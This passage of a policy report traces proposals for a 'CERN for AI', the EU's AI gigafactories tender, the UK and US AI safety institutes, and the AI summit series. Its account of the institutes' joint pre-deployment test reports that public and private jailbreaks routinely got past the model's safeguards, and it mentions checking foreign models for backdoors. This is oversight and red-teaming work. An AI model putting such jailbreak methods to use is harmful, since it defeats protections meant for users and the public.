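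The Centre's fuller design followed in early 2025. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) put the cost of the first three years at €30–35 billion. The proposed institution would study how to make AI systems reliable and understand their inner workings, then scale up the most promising methods, build applications and develop hardware. Programme directors with considerable freedom would fund teams at universities and companies, while in-house teams would do the work that needed secrecy or very close cooperation.

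Member countries would keep ultimate control through a board of representatives, with advice from two independent expert boards. The first members would be the EU countries, their partners in the European Economic Area, and other trusted countries such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Money would come from the EU, member governments and companies, with further income from licences and renting out computing power.

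The plan by Petropoulos and colleagues is named after CERN but borrows surprisingly little from it. They took its research structure from ARPA, the American defence research agency that gives programme managers money and wide discretion. They were following Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, whose 2024 report on European competitiveness had recommended the ARPA model. They also rejected a separate treaty in favour of a "joint undertaking", a body that the EU sets up under its own law to run research with partners. They hoped this form would combine public accountability with the flexibility of a start-up.

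### The two proposals set against CERN

| Feature | CERN | Closed laboratory | Centre for Future Generations' laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Treaty among states | Intergovernmental body (Hogarth) or coalition of companies and countries (Brundage) | EU joint undertaking |
| Money | Governments, according to national income | Not settled | EU, governments, companies, licences and rent |
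| Site | One main site | One (Hogarth) or possibly several (Brundage) | One research hub, one to five computing sites |
| Results | Published | Guarded, at least until a system is safe | Open or secret according to risk |
| Military work | Barred | Undecided | Defence against cyberattacks among the aims |
| Equipment too costly for one member | Yes | For most countries, but not for the largest companies | For most countries, but not for the largest companies |
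| Commercial rivals | None | Illegal (Hogarth) or left far behind (Brundage) | Many |

A closed AI laboratory differs most from CERN in its openness. A physicist who reads CERN's results still needs a collider to do much with them. Training is the expensive part of AI, so someone who stole a model's weights could run it on far cheaper equipment than its makers needed. A laboratory working on dangerous systems therefore could not publish everything. But publication is also how CERN shares its benefits fairly, because a small contributor can read the same papers as a large one. Members of a closed laboratory would have to trust whoever controlled the weights.

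To replace some of that trust, Brundage would disclose who can change a model's behaviour, protect whistleblowers, and let outside scientists study the models on site or through restricted connections. He would also experiment with dividing the technical secrets among the staff so that no single leaker knew them all, although he concedes that dividing them too much could make it impossible to win outsiders' confidence. Reddel and Pataki propose tiers of security for the European laboratory, with more open work in the lowest tier. Neither arrangement would give members anything as simple as CERN's duty to publish.

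Commercial rivals cause even more difficulty. An AI laboratory would compete for chips and engineers with some of the world's richest firms, whereas CERN does not have to outbid a company for its magnets. The Centre's budget is €10 billion to €12 billion a year, while Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. Petropoulos and colleagues acknowledge this, but they point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had done very well with relatively modest resources, as a sign that the richest developer won't necessarily win. DeepSeek's success is a reason to fund new methods, but a weaker reason to expect a lasting lead, since a richer company can adopt any method the laboratory publishes and run it on more chips.

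CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* reports that in October 2026 CERN itself agreed to work with a French company, Mistral, to build an AI model trained on billions of simulated particle collisions. CERN can offer about a million terabytes of its own experimental data.

Hogarth would outlaw projects that rival the Island, a power CERN has never had or needed. The nearest precedent for this ban is the international monopoly on dangerous nuclear work in the Baruch Plan. The comparison with CERN makes the Island sound much gentler than it is, because governments would have to find and stop every project outside it. That would require inspectors with more power than the IAEA's.

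### What the European Union chose to fund

Von der Leyen invoked CERN again at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, this time to describe a different project. She launched InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", very large data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. In the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), she called this public-private partnership "akin to a CERN for AI". The news service Science|Business pointed out that the Commission had earlier promised a research council on CERN's model and was now presenting the gigafactories as the way to deliver it.

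The research council became a much smaller scheme called RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe). The Commission began a pilot in November 2025 with about €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. RAISE is a "virtual" institute, with no treaty or central laboratory. In early 2026, Hoos and Irgens described the Commission's AI-for-science plans as largely a bundle of Horizon Europe funding calls.

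The planned gigafactories had grown by the time the tender opened on 30 July 2026. EuroHPC, a joint undertaking of the EU and participating countries that already provides public supercomputers, invited bids for up to seven sites, according to the EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Industry-led consortia would build and run the sites, and public bodies would support them by buying computing time in advance. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the minimum at 75,000 advanced chips for each of four medium sites and 100,000 for each of three large ones.

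The headline sum was €30 billion, with up to €10 billion from public budgets and the rest from investors. Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) puts the EU's own contribution at up to €500 million or €1 billion per site, depending on the category. If the larger amount goes to the large sites, the calculation is:

- four medium sites × €0.5 billion = €2 billion
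- three large sites × €1 billion = €3 billion
- EU maximum = €5 billion, which national governments must at least match

Much less than that was certain. Open Future counted only about €1 billion in firm EU money, because most of the rest depends on the next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, citing Politico, reported that 18 of the 27 member states had pledged a total of about €3 billion. The Dutch government wrote that it had no room in its budget and did not want to commit to a large advance purchase.

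The timetable slipped as well. EuroHPC first set a deadline of 12 November 2026 for bids. In October it moved the date to 3 December, after no bids had arrived, according to Infobae's unnamed sources. The EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that bidders for the medium sites were then given until 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that bidders for the large sites later got until 30 December.

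Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, called the November delay very regrettable but said that member states had asked for it. In ECO's *Comisária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026), she also said the Commission had expected four or five proposals and received 77 early expressions of interest. She hoped the projects could start within a year. Almost two years after the Paris announcement, the Commission had not chosen any gigafactories.

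### Is it a CERN?

Hoos and Irgens say the gigafactories do not follow the CERN model, and accuse the Commission of "playing with words". They list the features that they think made CERN succeed, most of which the gigafactories lack. The gigafactories' legal basis is an EU regulation and a set of purchasing contracts. At least 65 per cent of the money is to come from industry, whereas CERN relies on governments. Companies will run the sites, which will be spread over at least seven countries. Hoos and Irgens want a group of willing governments to found a single research centre by treaty, independent of both industry and the Commission.

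By their standard, the Centre for Future Generations' plan isn't a CERN either, since it allows company funding and works through an EU joint undertaking. They also represent laboratories that would benefit from a large public research centre, and we cannot tell from one successful organisation which of its features made it succeed. Still, their description of the gap is accurate.

The Commission's case rests on access to computing power. Von der Leyen said in Paris that developers should compete on how innovative they are, not only on their money or access to chips (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). She argued that CERN brings talented people together around a machine, and that the gigafactories would do the same for researchers, entrepreneurs and investors. If access is the aim, a single site matters much less than in particle physics, because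 people can use a data centre remotely.

There is also a financial argument for an industrial model. The Commission estimated that each site would cost at least €4–5 billion. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the tender documents justify a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model" on the grounds that the sites must cover their own costs over the long term. Purely public funding on this scale would have been hard to get with national budgets as tight as the Dutch one.

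This is a reasonable case for distributed computing centres, but not for calling them a CERN. Like CERN, the gigafactories give many users equipment they could not buy themselves, but so does a commercial data centre. CERN's members also agree on a common research programme, and the gigafactory tender has no equivalent. EuroHPC's existing supercomputers, which scientists across Europe apply to use, are closer to the CERN model, whereas EuroHPC will be a customer of the gigafactories.

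Europe's experience also casts doubt on Brundage's diagnosis. Petropoulos and colleagues published a costed design, with legal advice, about two weeks before von der Leyen spoke in Paris. That may have been too late to influence the launch, but the Commission had nearly 18 months before it opened the tender. It still chose data centres run by industry. Money and national budgets look like the bigger obstacles, at least in Europe. Brundage may still be right about a global laboratory, since nobody has yet offered governments an equally complete plan for one.

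### Does the idea distract from verification?

Some campaigners for an AI treaty object to the whole idea of a shared laboratory. They say governments are short of political will and enforcement, and more research would not fix either. They consider a new European laboratory politically realistic, but think it would probably trail the leading companies and so do little to make their systems safer. Merging those companies during a worldwide pause might help a great deal, but the campaigners don't expect the companies to accept a merger. They want governments to agree on red lines first and then create a body like the IAEA to check compliance.

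The objection is strongest against the European plans, because a gigafactory does not help outsiders check what American or Chinese companies are doing. But the money comes from industry and research budgets, and those governments seem unlikely to have spent it on inspectors otherwise, so the campaigners stand to lose mostly political attention.

The objection is weaker against Brundage's proposal, because his first step would produce some of the tools that inspectors need. He wants joint work on tamper-proof chip identifiers and location trackers, which he expects to widen the range of agreements that governments could make. He also wants ways for sceptical outsiders to confirm that a model is safe without being able to steal it. Hogarth's Island could not enforce its monopoly without verification. A government that took either proposal seriously would therefore have to start with much of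 the work that the treaty campaigners want.

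## National AI safety institutes and their domestic models

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, set up to test AI models, in November 2023, and Japan followed in early 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) treats these three as the first wave. Britain and the United States both drew on domestic models rather than copying an international agency. British ministers modelled their institute on a team that had bought vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic, while the American government put its institute inside the country's century-old measurement agency.

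### From buying vaccines to testing models

Britain's institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had a different job. Rishi Sunak's government promised the taskforce £100 million on 24 April 2023 and named it after the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* described it as "modelled on the success of the COVID-19 Vaccines Taskforce". It would build "sovereign" British capabilities, encourage businesses to adopt AI and invest in infrastructure and public services. The announcement mentioned safety often, largely as a way to win the trust of businesses and the public.

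The emphasis had changed by 18 June, when the government named Ian Hogarth chair of the Foundation Model Taskforce, two months after he proposed his closed "Island". The taskforce would do safety research before the autumn summit at Bletchley Park. *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* added that AI companies had promised it "early or priority access" to their models. In September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce and described its mission as evaluating risks, because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework" (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). In November the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute.

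Ministers chose the vaccine model before they settled on testing, so that precedent can't have given them the idea of a testing institute.

The Vaccine Taskforce was above all a buyer. The government set it up in April 2020, when nobody knew whether any COVID-19 vaccine would work. As the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* recounts, its specialists gave each candidate a 5 to 10 per cent chance of proving safe and effective, so the team ordered several, made by different methods. If seven candidates had independent chances, the probability that at least one would succeed was:

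- at 10 per cent each, 1 − 0.9⁷ = 52 per cent
- at 5 per cent each, 1 − 0.95⁷ = 30 per cent

The team had outline deals for seven vaccines by mid-November 2020, having negotiated each one separately instead of using a standard purchasing procedure. The two taskforces compare as follows:

| Feature | Vaccine Taskforce | AI taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| Outside chair | Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist | Ian Hogarth, a technology investor |
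| Link to the prime minister | Boris Johnson appointed Bingham and set her objectives | Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary |
| Hiring | Staff from the civil service, companies and universities | Researchers with over 50 years' combined experience within 11 weeks, up from one researcher with three years' |
| Budget | £5.2 billion, agreed in July 2020 | £100 million to start with |
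| Control of spending | A panel of four ministers took the key decisions | Ordinary departmental and Treasury controls |
| Hold over companies | Orders for more than 350 million doses | Voluntary promises of access |

The first three rows are a fair match. In June the government had also promised Hogarth the vaccine team's "agility and delegated authority", but in his September progress report he wrote that the taskforce "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". The vaccine team had formally been subject to the usual civil service procedures too, so the difference was smaller than it sounds. But it got quicker approval from ministers and had a protected budget, according to British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*. Its budget was also 52 times the size of the taskforce's.

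Bingham's team had money to buy vaccines, which gave it leverage over companies that Hogarth's team never had. A vaccine maker hoping for an order had good reason to show its data to the government's experts. AI developers weren't waiting for a British order, and Hogarth's taskforce could offer them little except expertise and goodwill.

The new team's director, Ollie Ilott, had run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team, though not the vaccine programme, and had then led the prime minister's domestic private office. Hogarth used a nuclear comparison only to compliment Ilott, praising his "General Groves" energy, a reference to the army officer who ran the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb.

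Britain borrowed some of the Vaccine Taskforce's procedure, chiefly the outside chair and the direct line to the prime minister, but not its function. The government said at the time that it intended to borrow from the Taskforce, which is good evidence that it did. The similarity alone would prove little because both features are common.

A later government has used the same model for another purpose. In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham made Lord Vallance chair of a new AI Taskforce (Markson, 2026, *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce*). Vallance had provided scientific leadership for the vaccine team while he was the government's chief scientific adviser. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* again cited the vaccine team's lessons, this time for improving public services and economic growth. Ministers seem to value the precedent as a way of organising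 urgent work of any kind.

By its *Fourth progress report*, after nearly a year of operation, the UK AISI had grown to more than 30 technical researchers and was opening an office in San Francisco. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, it became the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. This was only a partial break, since the advisory board of September 2023 had already included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser.

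### Inside the American measurement agency

The Biden administration placed the American institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Its scientists maintain units of measurement, supply reference materials that laboratories use to check their instruments, and write technical guidance that companies usually don't have to follow.

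The choice is easy to explain without a foreign model. Congress had already told NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which it published in January 2023. President Biden asked NIST for guidelines on testing advanced models in his executive order of 30 October 2023. The administration could also open a new office within NIST immediately, whereas creating a new agency would have required a law.

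The institute's position was insecure because no law authorised it. In October 2024 companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI urged Congress to authorise it by the end of the year, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Congress did not authorise it that year.

NIST's tradition suits an office that designs tests, runs them and reports how uncertain the results are. It also suits one that brings rivals together, and more than 200 organisations joined the institute's research consortium. But NIST does not license products or fine companies, and it could not make a developer hand over a model. In 2002, after the collapse of the World Trade Center, Congress gave NIST teams the power to enter the sites of building failures and demand evidence, but it gave the AI institute no similar powers.

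CSIS suggested a different American precedent, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests new cars and awards them up to five stars. The think tank hoped that AI companies would one day advertise good test results as carmakers do. CSIS made this comparison a year after the institute's founding, so it isn't evidence of what the founders had in mind. It also leaves out the highway agency's power to write binding safety standards and order recalls.

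On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) kept the centre in NIST and preserved its voluntary agreements with developers. The centre would test for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and examine foreign models for backdoors. Lutnick also asked it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

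Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation and competition. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group that had campaigned for the institute, MacKenzie saw the same core mission continuing under a new name.

MacKenzie has the better case on testing, because the institute's national-security work began before it was renamed. In November 2024 it set up a testing taskforce with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Security Agency (NSA). Carvao is more accurate about the centre's wider purpose, because resisting foreign rules was a new task. NIST later renamed its AI consortium as well, which FedScoop described as a continuing move away from safety.

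### One test, step by step

The two institutes published their first joint pre-deployment test in November 2024. They had examined an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, in these steps:

1. Anthropic voluntarily gave both institutes a version of the model before its release. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* presented this as part of its continuing work with outside experts. The institutes said only that access lasted for "a limited period", without giving the number of days.
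2. Staff ran trial versions of the tests on a practice set of tasks. They read the results for faults that could make the model look weaker than it was, then adjusted the instructions and software.
3. Each institute ran its own full set of tests. They covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the safeguards meant to stop the model from answering harmful requests.
4. The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings. It released the model on 22 October.
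5. They published a summary and a technical report on 19 November, four weeks after the release.

In many tests the model worked as an agent. Software gave the model a task and a description of its tools, and the model responded with an action, such as a command to run. The software ran the command in an isolated computer environment and returned the result. This repeated until the model finished or reached the step limit.

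NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives these scores, in which the comparison models were an earlier Claude and two OpenAI models:

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Cybersecurity tasks at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human improvement) | US | 57% | 48% |
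| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |

Some of these differences are very small. On the American cybersecurity test, one model completed 13 of 40 tasks (32.5 per cent) and the other completed 14 (35 per cent). The institutes measured uncertainty by the standard error, which for pass-or-fail tasks is roughly √(0.325 × 0.675 ÷ 40), or 7.4 percentage points, well above the 2.5-point gap between the models.

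The American institute found that the model scored well below human experts on most multiple-choice questions about practical biology research. But with software tools, the model beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute kept its biology findings private.

Publicly known "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions, defeated the safeguards in most of the American institute's attempts. The British institute routinely got past them using public and private methods. NIST noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other models. In its summary, NIST mentioned no change that Anthropic made as a result of the tests. Neither institute could have delayed the release.

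The US and UK AI safety institutes did not claim to have certified the model. In their technical report, they warned readers not to take the results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release" and said that naming a commercial product did not mean endorsing it (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Such caution is normal for a measurement agency, but it also meant that no score could count as a failure.

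The institutes repeated the exercise with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, testing three areas but not safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). OpenAI had given them an early version that lacked some of the protections planned for the public release and had trouble using software tools. Specialists from the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, read records of the model's attempted cyberattacks. The institutes could measure dangerous skills this way, but they had not examined the product customers would use.

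### Set against a nuclear inspection

| Question | IAEA safeguards inspection | Joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Right of entry | A binding agreement with the country | The developer's consent |
| Scope | Nuclear material and sites, checked against the government's declarations | Skills and safeguards in four areas, with no declaration to check |
| Consequence | The agency's board can refer a violation to the UN Security Council | Findings go to the developer and, in part, to the public |

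Countries that obstruct nuclear inspectors, as Iran and North Korea have done, break a commitment. An AI developer can decline a voluntary test without breaking any law, and the public may never find out.

The difference in scope is just as important. Nuclear inspectors check a government's accounts, but Anthropic had not declared to the institutes that its model would score below some limit, so the institutes had no such claim to verify. They studied the model's abilities, and their results might help someone else decide whether it was dangerous. An inspectorate would need some of the same testing methods, as well as agreed limits and a right to inspect.

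### A network of ten members

By late 2024 several other governments had set up or were planning their own institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Its ten members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, which served as the first chair.

CSIS's survey of the members found that several used domestic institutions to host their institutes. Japan used its Information-technology Promotion Agency, South Korea an electronics research institute, and Singapore a centre at Nanyang Technological University. Australia and Kenya had not yet said whether they would set up an institute. The established institutes typically had about 20 to 30 staff and a budget of around $10 million a year, although Britain was spending about £50 million. Only the EU's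 AI Office had a regulatory role, which included investigating breaches of the law.

Because their powers differed so much, the members could cooperate most easily on methods. American, British and Singaporean experts led a first joint exercise, which tested Llama 3.1. Meta had already published the model's weights, so the testers did not have to ask for early access. They tested the model's general knowledge, its tendency to make up facts and its performance in several languages. According to NIST's fact sheet on the launch of the International Network, they learned that small differences in method could affect the results.

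In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name too, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It had the same ten members, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name could almost describe NIST's work. NIST said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the members' early consensus on automated testing reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, and promised to keep promoting "gold-standard measurement science" and American interests.

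NIST has a reason to emphasise its own influence, but British evidence supports the claim. The network completed its first guidance for independent evaluators around its 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guidance includes advice on choosing benchmarks, getting a model's best performance and keeping usable records. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that it builds on existing publications, most notably one by NIST. An American domestic tradition has therefore had some influence on the shared methods, though the network still cannot require a test.

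### Who sees the models first

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting the British institute test it beforehand, although it had given American bodies access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had received the model. By contrast, OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

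Later that month Politico reported that the Trump administration had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. ITPro traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior American official defended the request, saying that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

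The news came while Burnham was at the United Nations promoting the institute as a leader in AI safety. The institute had the largest budget of any such body, but it depended on models made abroad. In 2020 Bingham's team had supply contracts with the foreign companies it relied on, whereas the AI institute had only voluntary arrangements, which another government could interrupt with a request.

The administration reversed its position in October. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, citing the Telegraph, reported on 11 October that American developers could again give Britain early access. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III with helping to bring ministers and technology executives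 together.

In NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan said he was very confident that the institute could test the latest generation of models. But he added that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

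## The summit series and earlier summit diplomacy

Britain's institute depends on promises that companies and governments can withdraw, and many of those promises were made at the AI summits. The summits are just as informal, with no treaty, secretariat or permanent membership. One government invites others, they agree on a text, and another government offers to hold the next meeting.

The UN's yearly climate conferences, the COPs, work differently because they are meetings of countries that have joined a treaty. Every party has a seat, and the treaty's secretariat organises the event. The G7 has no treaty, but its membership is fixed and its members take turns hosting in a set order. Scientists have also held influential meetings, though they cannot commit their governments to anything. At Asilomar, California, in 1975, biologists agreed on precautions for experiments that combine DNA from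 different organisms. Since 1957, the Pugwash conferences have brought together scientists from rival countries to discuss nuclear weapons.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) points out that governments usually set up an organisation first and let its secretariat call the summits. The AI series began with the summits, so any permanent organisation would have to grow out of them.

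### The Nuclear Security Summits

The closest earlier match is a series of summits on nuclear terrorism. In Prague in April 2009, President Obama called for a worldwide effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. A year later, 47 countries met in Washington, 38 of them represented by their head of state or government. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* records that 53 countries attended the next two summits, in Seoul in 2012 and The Hague in 2014. All except Russia returned to Washington for the last summit in 2016.

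Every country had to accept the communiqué at each nuclear security summit, so the texts were mostly voluntary recommendations with many caveats. To avoid this limit, Obama asked each government to bring a "house gift", a specific promise about what it would do at home. Governments reported on their progress at the next summit. Ukraine, for example, promised in 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium and had shipped all of it out by 2012. Thirty countries made 67 such promises in 2010 and had kept about 80 per cent of them by the 2012 Seoul summit.

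In Seoul, groups of countries also began to make joint promises, known as "gift baskets". Only the countries that joined a basket had to agree to it, so a reluctant government could stay out but could not weaken the text. Countries offered 13 baskets in 2012, 14 in 2014 and 21 in 2016. In the most ambitious basket of 2014, 35 countries promised to meet the intent of the IAEA's security recommendations, which are normally only advisory.

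Kutchesfahani and Davenport (2018) thought the communiqués were largely symbolic and credited most of the tangible progress to these individual and joint promises. They cite a count of more than 935 national commitments over the whole series. The White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) counted just over 260 at the first three summits, more than three-quarters of which had been carried out, and nearly 90 more at the last. The totals are so far apart that the two counts must have used different definitions. Some governments would surely have acted without a summit.

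The physical results are easier to judge. By the White House's count, countries removed highly enriched uranium and plutonium from more than 50 facilities in 30 countries, or confirmed that they had diluted the uranium. The total was enough for more than 150 weapons. A rough calculation puts that in proportion:

- 150 weapons × 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount the IAEA associates with a first bomb = 3.75 tonnes
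- 3.75 tonnes ÷ roughly 2,000 tonnes of weapons-usable material worldwide = about 0.2 per cent

The percentage understates the achievement, because a thief needs only one badly guarded building, and whole regions no longer had any of this material. But the summits covered only civilian material. In 2016 several countries would not sign even a modest statement about securing their military stocks, according to NTI's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation complained in 2014 that many countries with large amounts of material were staying out of important gift baskets.

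The series ended as planned, in Obama's last year in office. Governments adopted five action plans that passed the work to the UN, the IAEA, Interpol and two existing partnerships. Forty countries also set up a contact group so the officials who had prepared the summits would keep meeting.

### Did the AI organisers copy it?

There is little sign that the Nuclear Security Summits shaped the AI summits. Henry de Zoete, who now runs Britain's AI Security Institute, led the preparations for Bletchley as the prime minister's AI adviser. He was also a main contributor to the 2025 memo by Velasco and colleagues, which draws on a workshop with organisers of earlier AI summits. They looked for models for choosing hosts, setting agendas and running a secretariat, and considered the COPs, the G7, the G20 and the European Union's rotating presidency, but never mention the Nuclear Security Summits. The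 memo was written more than a year after Bletchley, so it isn't direct evidence of what officials had in mind in 2023, but its contributors would have had good reason to mention the nuclear series if it had been the model.

The officials' careers also suggest that the G7 and G20 served as precedents. Jonathan Black, one of the two representatives the UK government sent to negotiate with other countries before Bletchley, had been Britain's "sherpa", or chief negotiator, for both groups. He would have known how to prepare a leaders' meeting without a treaty or secretariat. It is therefore plausible that the summit borrowed its procedure from those groups, though his career alone can't prove it.

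Outside analysts have mostly compared the AI summits with the COPs. Just after Bletchley, *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) suggested combining open discussions with closed negotiations between governments, as the COPs do. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris, What Future AI Summits Must Learn from Climate Change* cited the Kyoto climate agreement as a warning, because its negotiators had been too optimistic about American domestic support. It also conceded that climate talks had never involved the same kind of national security rivalry between the United States and China.

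The AI organisers could have copied the nuclear series. CFR's *Nuclear Security Summits* describes how the Global Health Security Agenda, an international effort against epidemics, adopted gift baskets under the name "action packages". South Korea hosted the second meeting of both the nuclear and the AI series, so its officials may have applied some of their experience from the first to the second, but this is a guess. On the available evidence, the AI organisers did not borrow even the nuclear summits' name, but faced a similar problem and arrived at a similar format.

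### Bletchley and Seoul

Rishi Sunak's government invited 27 countries and the European Union to Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, on 1–2 November 2023. More than 100 representatives of governments, companies, academia and campaign groups attended, according to Cooley's *Beyond the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023). On the first day the governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration, in which they accepted that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to keep working together on the risks. On the second day a smaller group of leaders, without China, agreed a separate statement on testing models.

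The hosts also commissioned the scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio and announced that South Korea and France would hold the next summits. *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, from the Institute for Government, described the package as limited in focus but close to the best that had seemed plausible two weeks earlier.

Critics objected to the guest list. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* criticized how late some participants from outside government had learned of their invitations, a month or less before the summit. British visas took about three weeks on average, and people from poorer countries also had to find money for the trip.

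Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit of 21–22 May 2024, a partly virtual event that CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* calls a "mini summit". Velasco and colleagues record the same 28 invited participants as at Bletchley. The organisers kept safety as a theme and added innovation and inclusivity. China took part but did not sign the ministers' closing statement.

The most important text came from companies. Sixteen developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Samsung and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) summarises the main promises:

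- They would carry out "red-team" testing, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses.
- They would protect their models' weights from theft.
- They would publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks.

Each company was to name in its framework the level at which a risk would become intolerable. It promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risk below that level. But each company set its own level, and no outside body could overrule it.

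The companies had until the Paris summit to publish their frameworks. Wildeford wrote from Paris, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, that many were doing so. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had published frameworks, Google DeepMind had updated its own, and OpenAI had reported on its progress. This is the closest the AI summits have come to the house gifts, with a specific promise made at one summit and a result due at a later one.

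The results of the AI summits were much harder to check, though. Other countries could weigh the uranium that Ukraine shipped, but an AI company could meet the publication deadline with a document it had written itself. No one would know until later whether the company would hold back a profitable model, and the summit hosts could not enforce its promise to do so.

### Paris and New Delhi

Britain and South Korea had already left "safety" out of the Seoul summit's title, and France called its meeting on 10–11 February 2025 the AI Action Summit. The organisers expected more than 90 countries. Velasco's *The AI Summit Series* lists five areas of work for the summit: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation, trust in AI (which included safety as one topic), and global governance.

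About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. The statement set no new deadline for companies like the one they had accepted in Seoul. India became the next host.

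India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026 and organised its programme around seven "chakras", including science and human capital. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) reported that the series had come to include more countries, companies and organisations than ever before. Technical experts criticised the design, and there was concern that the summit was sidelining civil society groups, some of which planned to attend fringe events instead.

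The governments agreed the New Delhi Declaration, and the organisers announced hosts through 2028. Switzerland had offered to hold the 2027 summit in Geneva. But in July 2026 *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 memo, found that the series still relied on an improvised secretariat and on agendas set by each host.

### Did changing hosts dissolve the safety agenda?

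Chatham House blamed an overcrowded agenda, in which safety and security, once the summits' defining subjects, had to compete for attention with promises to speed up AI and spread it more widely. Velasco had given a similar warning before the Paris summit, predicting that ministers and company heads would stop coming to a summit on AI in general because they already had the G7, the G20, Davos and several UN meetings to attend. Velasco also warned that they could not work seriously on five subjects in two days, and that each new host would find it harder to build on the last one's results.

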